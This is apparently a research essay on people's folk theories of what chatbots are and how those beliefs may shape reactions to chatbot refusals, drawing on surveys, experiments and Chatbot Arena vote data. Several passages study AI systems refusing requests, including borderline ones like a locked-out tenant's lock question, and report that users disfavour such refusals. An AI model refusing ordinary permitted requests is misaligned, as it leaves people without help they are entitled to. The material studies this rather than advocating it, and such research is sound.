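# What people think chatbots are, and how that shapes their reactions to refusals

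## Folk theories, refusals and how they might be linked

A chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots sometimes refuse a request, for instance because the answer could help someone hurt another person. Some users find a given refusal sensible, some resent it, and some call it censorship. People also differ in what they believe a chatbot is, but it is still unclear how far those beliefs explain their reactions.

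Suppose a tenant who has locked herself out of her flat asks a chatbot how to open a simple pin lock, and it replies with one sentence saying it can't help. Her request is honest, but a burglar could have typed the same words.

How she interprets the reply may depend on what she thinks a chatbot is. If she sees it as an instrument that should do what its user directs (the tool view), the refusal is a fault or a limit that somebody has set too strictly. If she believes it thinks, wants things or feels (the mind view), she could conclude either that it had qualms about helping a possible burglar or that it would gladly have helped but someone stopped it. If she thinks it holds the answers and reports them without self-interest or bias (the oracle view), it must know how a pin lock works and be withholding that. Or she may attribute the reply to the operator, the company that trains or runs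 the chatbot and sets its rules, and think the company is protecting itself from a lawsuit. People can easily combine these readings, for example by thinking of the chatbot as a tool and also believing that a nervous company has made it much less useful.

### What a folk theory is

Each of the tenant's readings rests on a folk theory, an untrained account of what something is and how it works, which people use to explain and predict what it does. The idea comes from psychology, particularly the view that people's concepts are part of small theories of the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, using a concept on this view means reasoning about causes and explanations. Gelman and Legare's 2011 review article, *Concepts and Folk Theories*, defined folk theories as "intuitive causal explanatory theories" that people use to explain the world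 and act on it. Folk theories can be both useful and wrong. In Annual Reviews' *An Interview with Susan A. Gelman* (2012), Gelman describes an inborn essentialist bias, a tendency to assume that members of a category share some hidden nature. It helps children learn categories, but it also misleads people about race and gender.

Social media researchers took up the idea in the 2010s, when Facebook and Twitter users could not inspect how their feeds worked. For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their News Feed. They found ten folk theories of how Facebook chooses posts, including that it chooses them at random.

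A year later, in *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz studied the #RIPTwitter protest. It began in February 2016, when BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one that an algorithm would order by relevance. They collected 102,827 tweets with the hashtag, sorted about 10,000 by hand and used those to train software to sort the rest. Users resisted mostly because they thought the change would break their expectations of Twitter, and those with a more specific theory of the algorithm also tended to react in more specific terms. The case is a useful precedent for chatbots because Twitter had not made the change, so people were reacting to their beliefs about the algorithm rather than to experience of it. It is weaker as evidence that those beliefs caused the reactions, because both were measured from the same short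 tweets, and a detailed tweet will tend to be detailed about both.

DeVito and colleagues also found Gelman and Legare's definition too strict because it requires causal reasoning, so they widened it to include opinions and attitudes about a system's consequences. The wider definition causes a problem when applied to refusals. If "chatbots exist to keep things from us" counts as a folk theory, it will predict who calls a refusal censorship, because the belief already contains the complaint. The narrower definition works better here because it treats a folk theory as a claim about what a chatbot is and how it works. Someone could hold such a theory and still be content with the chatbot.

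Folk theories differ from attitudes, which are leanings for or against something. Two people can agree that a chatbot is only a tool, even if only one of them loves it. A metaphor is a way of talking, which may or may not have a theory behind it. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, treated metaphors as raw evidence. They collected metaphors for the Facebook News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together, to group them into underlying folk theories, and only then looked for the attitudes they carried. A metaphor can also become a folk theory. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the example of "stochastic parrots", which began as shorthand for a particular critique of language models and became a folk theory once people used it as a general account of what the models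 are.

The term mental model is harder to separate from folk theory, and authors use it loosely. It usually means a working picture of how one particular system behaves, good enough to predict what the next action will do. If the tenant has noticed that rewording a question often gets her an answer, she has a mental model of sorts, even if she doesn't know why that works. A folk theory would explain why, though it need not be correct. Most people do not know how language models learn, according to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, but their beliefs on the subject can still shape what they do.

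### What counts as a refusal, and where refusals come from

Researchers define refusal differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines it as a response that declines a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people using chatbots for mental health support, counts any failure to engage with a request in the way its context led the user to expect, including replies that merely change the subject. The narrow definition relies on a motive that users cannot check, and the wide one includes many answers that are simply disappointing.

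A workable middle course is to call a reply a refusal when the chatbot declines all or part of the request, and then to classify it by the reason. In a policy refusal, as in the tenant's case, the request breaks a rule or could cause harm. In an epistemic refusal, the chatbot lacks the information to answer reliably, as it might if she asked which locksmith nearby was still open. Users may not be able to tell the two apart from the reply. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested only epistemic refusals, and some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question," a sentence the tenant could also get as a policy refusal.

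Some replies don't make it clear that anything is missing. In partial compliance, the chatbot gives general information and leaves out the specifics without saying that it is declining. For example, the tenant learns that a key lifts a row of sprung pins, and that her landlord may have a spare, but not how to lift the pins herself. Zheng and colleagues compared this style with open refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). An operator's system may also pass the conversation to a more cautious model without telling the user. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described something similar. The participant was asking about ritual uses of a prayer when "suddenly the safety model pops up" with a line about not being able to break curses, but had no way of knowing whether a different model had answered.

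Refusals can come from a model's training, from separate filters or from the operator's instructions. After a model has learned to predict text, its operator trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, and it comes to decline certain requests. Filters are programs that check the user's message or the model's reply and block what breaks the rules. Operators can also write standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives along with whatever the user types. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish filtering from training by the wording of replies. They attributed error messages and identically worded refusals to filters, and refusals in varying words to training. This is an assumption, though a reasonable one, and it takes many replies to apply. They had 156,486 replies in which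 to count repeats, but a user who has received only one refusal can't tell whether its wording repeats.

So she has to guess, and one popular guess is partly wrong. Many people picture refusals as a removable filter over a neutral core, which Lin lists among the six misconceptions. But the further training changes the model's weights, the same internal numbers that hold its knowledge, and even before that stage the model has absorbed the slants and omissions of its text. Lin's example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, shows why the picture is tempting. In the company's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Outside groups have edited or retrained the downloaded model so that it answers such questions and keeps most of its other abilities. They had to change the weights because removing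 the app's filters would have left the trained refusals in place. The filter picture matters because two of the tenant's readings depend on it: the silenced mind and the oracle that keeps its knowledge back.

The wording of a refusal can influence a user's guess about what caused it, because the reason it gives assigns responsibility to someone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models, and 77% of the replies did not deliver what was requested. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, which the researchers interpret as blaming the user's request. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules or guidelines, which places responsibility on whoever wrote them, and 1% pleaded inability. A user who concludes that a company is protecting itself is therefore usually inferring something the refusal didn't say. The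 reasons varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A safety classifier had labelled all the requests unsafe, so the shares may be different for borderline questions like the tenant's. Li and colleagues also did not ask users how they reacted to the reasons.

### From belief to demand

The suspected link between beliefs and reactions has four steps. The tenant holds a belief about what the chatbot is. When it refuses a request, she uses that belief to explain why. Her explanation influences whether she thinks the refusal was appropriate. Depending on that judgement, she might demand a setting that turns the limit off, published rules or a law, or she might demand nothing.

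It helps to separate how people explain a refusal and what they demand in response from whether they judge it wrong, because people can share a judgement and still demand different things. A tenant who sees the chatbot as an over-restricted tool and a tenant who sees it as a silenced mind will both judge the refusal wrong, but the first wants a better product and the second wants the company to stop interfering with the chatbot. A study that recorded only their judgements would group them together.

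There is some evidence for individual steps, but nearly all of it comes from cases other than refusals. For the step from belief to explanation, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) covers chatbot errors. In about 31% of their comments on the chatbot's responsibility, participants attributed control to the humans behind it, and one who wrote that "chatbots are pretty much tools" went on to hold their creators and users responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed manipulative chatbot replies to 34 people, who blamed the company, the model, the user, or some mixture. The paper also treats noticing a manipulation as separate from interpreting and resisting it, because a person can notice one and not mind.

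The nearest analogue for the step from explaining a refusal to judging it is more distant. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change their own settings, draws on earlier research into reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened or lost. That research suggests that reactance is more likely when a request seems to come from something with some social agency, and that a justification can soften it. If this applies to chatbots, the tenant should resent a refusal more if they see the chatbot as a mind than if they see it as a tool. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because a thermostat that turns itself down takes away warmth its owner already had, whereas the chatbot withholds something the tenant never had.

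In *Let Them Down Easy!*, the style of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in what participants thought the model ought to do, and the user's intent for less than 0.1%. Part of the tenant's judgement may therefore come from the reply itself, whatever she believed beforehand. Refusals can also change beliefs. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) found that people build their folk theories partly from their own dealings with chatbots, so someone who has met many refusals may believe that the company is protecting itself because of them. A study that asks about beliefs only after the refusal cannot show whether the beliefs shaped the reaction or the refusal shaped the beliefs.

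At the judgement step, it is easy to confuse acceptance, which means judging a refusal appropriate, with satisfaction or willingness to keep using the chatbot. The tenant might accept that a chatbot shouldn't teach strangers to open locks, be furious on her doorstep, and use it again the next morning to write an email. One of Tang and colleagues' participants had a similar reaction. When the chatbot stopped engaging and pointed him towards help, he was angry and felt that he was "losing a friend", but looking back, he said that it "did the right thing".

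Satisfaction can also differ from other judgements. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. In Zheng and colleagues' data, however, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again were closely related. A survey that measures only satisfaction will therefore often correctly indicate whether people would keep using a chatbot, but it will miss those who dislike a refusal and still approve of it.

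### Whether anyone has tested the whole chain

Apparently no study has measured what people believe a chatbot is and then recorded the same people's reactions to a policy refusal. Four searches of the arXiv preprint server and one of PubMed, the index of medical research, found none, though they could have missed a study published elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues' experiment, with 599 participants, was large enough for such a test, but it measured a personality trait, the need for definite answers, rather than beliefs about the chatbot. People high in that trait rated refusing systems more negatively, so differences between users do matter, but the experiment doesn't show whether differences in belief do.

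Tang and colleagues come closest to examining this link, though their study was small. They surveyed 32 users, only 13 of whom had experienced a refusal, and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Several users' accounts fit well with the idea that what people think a chatbot is shapes how they react to its refusals. The man who felt he was losing a friend had thought of ChatGPT as one, and complained, "how dare you? You're my friend". Another participant called hard refusals "corporate" and took them as a sign of the company's carelessness.

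A third user does not fit this pattern. This participant saw the chatbot as a tool and knew it was "just the machine with safety protocols", but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online quarrel. People feel betrayed by someone who was on their side, not by a tool that fails. Six interviews are too few to show whether the participant reacted according to a different belief from the one they stated, or whether beliefs about what a chatbot is affect reactions less than the proposed link implies.

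## How researchers find out what people think chatbots are

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so it is hard to tell whether that user believed something other than what they told the interviewer. Researchers have to infer beliefs from how people talk, which comparisons they draw or what number they tick on a scale. These methods can give different results for the same person, and most of them detect only some of the beliefs that could affect how someone reacts when a chatbot refuses.

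### Open questions, drawings and metaphors

In the focus groups for *Into the black box*, Li and colleagues let laypeople explain chatbots in their own words. Their beliefs fell into three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it produces an answer, what the chatbot is like, and what users expect of it. After the chatbot refused her, the tenant might have had a view in each area, on whether it knows how a pin lock works, whether it could have qualms, and whether it owed her an answer. Participants built some of their theories by interpreting terms they had come across, such as "machine learning", and by comparing chatbots with familiar objects. Focus groups are useful for discovering such beliefs but can't reliably show how common they are, since people pick up explanations from others in the room.

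Interviews avoid that problem, and a drawing can make a vague idea easier to discuss. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States. Each participant went through the steps of booking a New York hotel twice, once with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and once with ChatGPT, which used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. They then drew where they thought their information had gone and explained the drawing.

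For Gemini, the drawings showed four mental models. Four people drew the chatbot as a key player that did the work itself, and their trust in Google did not carry over to it. Four drew it as a medium through which they were dealing with Google. Another four did not distinguish between Gemini and Google, and one of them said, "if you're sharing with Gemini, you're sharing with Google". The other nine drew an agent that passed their requests straight to the hotel service, without going through Google. For ChatGPT, all 21 people drew the agent, and none of them included OpenAI, the company that runs it, in their account of where the data went.

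Twelve people therefore used different mental models for two chatbots within a single interview. This could matter for refusals because users can blame a company only if they have it in mind. Someone who equates Gemini with Google may attribute its refusals to Google but ChatGPT's refusals to the program itself. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues asked about personal data, not refusals. The hotel task probably also drew attention away from OpenAI and toward Expedia, which people know from booking hotels.

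Researchers can reach far more people by asking for metaphors. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants answered by completing a sentence that began "AI is like" and giving a reason. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand until 20 remained.

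No single metaphor dominated. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10%, brains 10%, search engines 9%, assistants 8%, robots 8% and computers 7%. Libraries accounted for 5%, teachers for 3%, friends for 2% and gods for 1%. These groups only partly match the tool, mind and oracle views. One respondent in the brain group wrote that AI "operates without emotions", which fits at most half of the mind view. Another, in the teacher group, chose a professor "because it always has the answer", which is close to the oracle view. The metaphors also helped explain how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the scores that the researchers derived from them raised this to 21%.

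None of the 20 groups concerns the company behind the system. The closest is a group about AI's effect on the future, in which one person expected it to serve "companies that already make too much money". The question may explain this, since people describing how a thing works are likely to leave out who owns it. The question was also about AI in general, not chatbots specifically. For Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), researchers asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% gave it, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Some of Cheng and colleagues' respondents were therefore probably describing fictional robots rather than chatbots.

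Multiple-choice questions produce different results again. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* and reported that 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% chose guessing the next words from learned patterns, 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% chose a human writing in the background. Regular users answered almost the same way, with 44% choosing the database.

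Nearly half of one sample picked the database answer from a list, while only 14% of another mentioned a search engine or a library unprompted. The questions and dates differ, which will account for some of the gap, but a list can also introduce people to a theory they had never considered. The database answer is not entirely wrong, since many chatbots now search the web before replying.

Cheng and colleagues also scored how human each metaphor made AI sound, using a tool called AnthroScore. It removes the word "AI" from a sentence and has a language model estimate which pronoun belongs in the gap:

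$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

If the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.30 and "it" a probability of 0.10, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the study, as comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common and comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. This may mean that people came to see AI as more human, but the score measures their choice of words, not what they meant. For example, the thief metaphors count as human-like, although their writers were mostly complaining about plagiarism and lost jobs.

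### Rating scales

Researchers who want to know whether people see a mind in a chatbot mostly use rating scales. In psychology, mind perception means seeing something as having mental capacities, whether or not it has them. In 2007, Gray, Gray and Wegner proposed that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency and experience. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe agency as the capacity to do things, such as plan, remember, communicate and control oneself, and experience as the capacity to feel things, such as pain, joy, fear and hunger. People in the 2007 research saw a typical human as high on both, a dog as high in experience and low in agency, and a robot as moderate in agency and low in experience.

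Researchers find these dimensions by having people rate many capacities and grouping the ratings by factor analysis, so the result depends on what they ask people to rate. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, describe two later findings that differ from the 2007 one. Weisman and colleagues (2017) needed three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), who studied ChatGPT, needed only two, but called them intelligence and experience.

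Some scales measure a person's general tendency towards anthropomorphism (attributing human characteristics to things that are not human) rather than their view of a particular machine. One is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, or IDAQ, by Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010). Respondents rate animals, natural things and devices from 0 to 10 on five qualities: having a mind, consciousness, free will, intentions and emotions. One item, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* quotes it, is "To what extent does a tree have a mind of its own?" The 15 ratings add up to a total between 0 and 150. The questionnaire also has 15 control items, such as how lethargic the average camera is. According to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, these measure how readily someone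 attributes qualities of any kind.

The Godspeed scales, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for research on robots, measure impressions of one machine. Respondents mark a point between two opposite words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike", usually on a five-point scale. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) used Godspeed to measure participants' impressions of the language-model system in the study, and the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) to measure their general tendency to see things as human-like. Using both lets researchers tell whether someone finds that system human-like or finds most things human-like.

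Researchers have also adapted or written questions for chatbots and other conversational agents. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants rated seven statements on seven-point scales. The first was "The agent has a mind of its own", and the others covered intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states, half related to intelligence, such as planning, and half to experience, such as guilt. They also rated whether it has conscious experiences, from 1 for "clearly does not" to 100 for "clearly has". *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used only one question, with seven possible answers from "completely machine-like" to "completely human-like".

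Suppose the tenant fills in several of these scales, with only four capacities for each of the 2007 dimensions to keep the example short. Her answers are made up.

| Scale | Her answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IDAQ (15 items, 0–10) | Nature 3 in total, animals 32, devices 7 | 42 out of 150 |
| Agency (1–7) | Communicating 7, remembering 6, planning 4, self-control 3 | Mean 5.0 |
| Experience (1–7) | Pain 1, fear 1, pleasure 1, joy 2 | Mean 1.25 |
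| Godspeed anthropomorphism (four word pairs, 1–5) | Natural 4, humanlike 4, conscious 1, lifelike 3 | Mean 3.0 |
| Seven statements about the agent (1–7) | Own mind 2, intentions 4, free will 1, consciousness 1, desires 1, beliefs 3, emotions 1 | Mean 1.9 |
| Conscious experiences (1–100) | 5 | 5 |

About three quarters of her IDAQ total comes from animals, so it reveals little about her view of machines. She scores exactly at the midpoint on Godspeed because she finds the chatbot's replies natural and human-sounding. She scores close to the bottom on the seven statements because she doesn't think sounding human means having an inner life. Researchers using only Godspeed would describe her as moderately inclined to humanise the chatbot, while those using only the seven statements would describe her as a sceptic. Her high agency score would fit either a tool view or a mind view, since she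 could believe that a tool remembers and communicates.

### How many people see a mind

The best-known early figure comes from Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 study. According to a review by Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, most of its US participants attributed at least some phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, to language models, and those more familiar with such systems attributed more. On a scale from 1 to 100 like the one in the table, even the tenant's 5 would count as "at least some".

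People seem less convinced that AI systems have experiences in a survey that asked for a probability. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024, along with 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things, such as pleasure and pain, from its own viewpoint. In one version of the questionnaire, respondents gave the probability that AI systems already had it. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority gave much larger numbers. The public's median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100.

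These findings are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot feels anything also attributes "some" possibility of experience to it. Most Americans don't rule out consciousness in chatbots, but most consider it very unlikely. The numbers also don't measure quite the same thing, because a rating of 5 out of 100 could mean a small chance of experience or a faint experience.

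Newer ratings separate thinking from feeling more clearly. Banks and Li recruited people at fairs, shops, campuses and a museum and had them rate AI in general on seven-point scales. The average was 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience, and no participant averaged above 4.7 for experience. The participants then chatted for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion the researchers had set up in the Replika app, and rated it at 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience. Passers-by who agree to a study of AI companions are not a representative sample, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the two dimensions than of the level of either in the population.

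### Changing the belief

Surveys cannot show whether a belief changes how someone behaves, because people who hold different beliefs also differ in many other ways. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, therefore tried to change people's beliefs. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. All the videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. In the middle, the machine video explained that a model simply predicts the next word, the tool video gave uses and tips, and the companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

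Participants then rated how capable they believed language models were of 40 things, including reasoning, having intentions and getting hungry, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable). The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. Factor analysis sorted the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological ones. The companion video raised cognitive ratings to 5.00, from 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional ratings to 2.15, from 1.62. It had no effect on physiological ratings, which stayed close to 1. Human-likeness ratings also rose, from 2.15 to 2.62.

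People who have just watched a video calling language models companions might repeat what they think the researchers want to hear. Chen and colleagues partly checked for this by removing the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and the effect remained. Participants had therefore generalised beyond what they had heard, but they could still have been trying to please the researchers.

The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with watching nothing. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, but ratings of cognitive capacities were well above it. Learning that a model only predicts words apparently did not stop people from thinking that it reasons and knows things. Both videos did make people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, and the tool group trusted a model's outputs more than the companion group did.

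In August 2025 the researchers ran a second study with 604 new participants to test whether the videos also changed behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and for each they saw a prewritten response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, participants might read that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants' answers matched Theta's.

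Participants agreed with the model's responses 75% of the time, and the video made almost no difference, with all four groups between 74% and 77%. They agreed with consistent responses 85% of the time and with contradictory ones 62% of the time. In the machine group, agreement with contradictory responses was lower, at 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may keep people more alert to unreliable answers. This is plausible, but the effect was modest and appeared only when responses were contradictory.

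The second study also found the companion effect on beliefs. Across the ten capacities that both studies covered, however, the average cognitive rating fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over the nine months, while the emotional rating stayed at about 2.1 to 2.2. The researchers suggest that growing familiarity may explain the drop. That is hard to reconcile with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that familiar users attributed more consciousness, although ratings of knowledge and reasoning need not change in the same direction as ratings of consciousness.

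A similar experiment could test refusals. Participants would watch the videos, make an honest but risky-sounding request like the tenant's, and judge the refusal they got. The reliance result suggests the effects would be small, because a video that changed what people said about language models barely changed how they used the models' answers. But people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives may matter more when it refuses a request than when it answers a factual question about Port Royal.

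### How far to trust the answers

People often talk about chatbots as if they had minds without believing it. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*. The interviewees lacked clear words for what chatbots do and used human ones such as "thinking". *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. If the tenant tells a friend that the chatbot "didn't want to help", she may mean no more than she would by saying that her printer doesn't want to print. An analyst who counts mental words in such remarks will overestimate how many people hold a mind view.

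The IDAQ has the opposite weakness. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* notes that it requires abstract judgements about whether objects have minds, whereas another questionnaire covers everyday thoughts, such as feeling that one's computer is "being deliberately awkward". Many people would agree with that statement but, on the IDAQ, give the average computer a zero for having a mind of its own.

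Psychologists distinguish explicit attribution, which people make knowingly, from implicit attribution, which they make automatically. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, tried to measure both with 137 Korean participants, mostly young adults, who discussed a stressful event with a scripted chatbot called Allen. The four explicit items, which included "I felt that Allen was able to think by itself", averaged 2.9 out of 7. For the implicit measure, participants saw a cartoon in which the chatbot receives an unwanted present and has to reply to the giver. Participants who explain the reply by the chatbot's feelings or motives are assumed to have treated it as having a mind, whatever their explicit ratings.

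Participants with higher explicit ratings found the chatbot's messages more helpful, whereas the link between implicit attribution and helpfulness depended on whether Allen offered information or emotional support. But the cartoon does not solve the problem of "as if" talk. People readily explain the motives of cartoon characters, so doing the same for a cartoon chatbot may only show that they understand the story. It is probably better to use two measures together, as *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) did with 1,101 people. Participants chatted with a model, filled in a Godspeed scale and then described the chatbot in a short paragraph, which AnthroScore rated.

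A person may also hold more than one view. Banks and Li note that someone can see a mind in an AI in one setting and deny it in another, and Wang and colleagues' participants switched mental models when they switched chatbots. To check what participants thought of Jackie, Banks and Li offered the descriptions "warm, empathetic entity" and "sophisticated program" and let people choose either, both or neither. Most other instruments don't allow for mixed views. A respondent who can write only one metaphor must leave out any others, and an average of 4 on a seven-point scale can come from someone who is unsure or from someone who is convinced at some moments and dismissive at others.

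The timing of the question also matters. Chiarella and colleagues cite evidence that people may form judgements about AI consciousness on the spot, depending on how and when a researcher asks. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who had watched the companion video gave lower cognitive ratings if they had already worked through Theta's answers (5.41) than if they had not (5.83).

Many of the scales can also be hard to apply to chatbots because researchers devised them for robots, animals or people. The original Godspeed scale for anthropomorphism includes a choice between "moving rigidly" and "moving elegantly", which doesn't apply to text on a screen. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of an AI companion in Japan, used four of that scale's five items. Lee and Hahn took their cartoon from a set of tasks for robots and judged that it was the only task in the set that made sense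 for a chatbot without a voice or a body.

The choice of categories can change a result. When Chen and colleagues first analysed their 470 participants, they used Weisman and colleagues' categories of body, heart and mind. That scheme puts "being conscious" and "having intentions" under body, with getting hungry, and "doing computations" under heart, with feeling embarrassed. The companion video seemed to raise ratings in all three categories by about the same amount. In the later analysis, they derived the groups from the ratings of language models instead, and found that the video affected ratings of thinking and feeling but not of bodily capacities.

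These scales all measure how much mind or humanity someone sees in a machine. None of them covers the tool view, the oracle view or beliefs about the operator, so a low score doesn't show what a person believes instead. The tenant's score of 1.25 for experience, for example, is consistent with all three. To find out which of these she holds, researchers would have to ask her to rate each belief separately, for the particular chatbot she uses, before it refuses her anything.

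## How people react when a chatbot refuses

Whatever people believe about chatbots, most dislike refusals. How much they dislike one depends a good deal on its wording and the reason it gives, and some people may not notice that the chatbot has refused. People's beliefs about chatbots can help explain these reactions only if they explain something that the reply itself doesn't.

### Bare refusals

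In one of the first experiments on the subject, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four ways of wording a refusal. The baseline was a brief denial with no reason, and the other three were factual, opinionated and diverting. One study covered requests the model was technically unable to fulfil, and a second covered requests its policies ruled out.

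Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, relevant and appropriate than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style. Appropriateness is the closest of these measures to acceptance, and the brief denial was rated lower on it even though none of the styles gives the user the requested answer. The tenant's one-sentence refusal belongs to the least popular type, so the style would explain some of her annoyance, whatever she thinks chatbots are.

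### Votes on real requests

Experiments like this one usually ask people to judge replies to requests that the researchers chose. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, receive replies from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. They vote before they learn which models wrote the replies, so their opinions of particular companies should have little influence.

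Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with one prompt and two replies. Pasch sorted 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest, with 88% accuracy on a test set. The "ethical" refusals are policy refusals, based on safety, law or propriety. The "technical" refusals are based on the model's limits, such as having no access to current gold prices, and include epistemic refusals. Pasch counted disclaimers separately, where the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

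| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, which is about what to expect when votes can also end in a tie. If two equally good answers tie 31% of the time, each wins about 34.5% of the time. Ordinary answers do slightly better than that because some of their opponents are refusals. Without ties, ordinary answers won 52% of the time, technical refusals 26% and ethical refusals 14%. Refusals probably tie so often because the other model has refused too.

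Voters choose between two replies without saying whether they thought the losing one was wrong. Pasch's figures therefore measure how much people prefer an answer to a refusal, which is closer to satisfaction than to acceptance.

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning the vote by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21, after allowing for the models involved, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt. Before looking at the data, Pasch had given reasons why either kind might be less popular. A technical refusal might make a model look incompetent, while an ethical one might reassure people that it is responsible. Or people might see a technical limit as nobody's fault and an ethical refusal as a judgement on their intentions. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that refusals tend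 to raise the moral stakes even when they open with an apology, which would make the second possibility more likely.

Hurt feelings may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of refusal respond to different prompts. If a voter asks for today's gold price and one model replies that it has no live data while the other invents a figure, the voter may well distrust the figure and prefer the refusal. But if a voter asks for a rude joke and one model declines, the other model's joke is exactly what the voter wanted.

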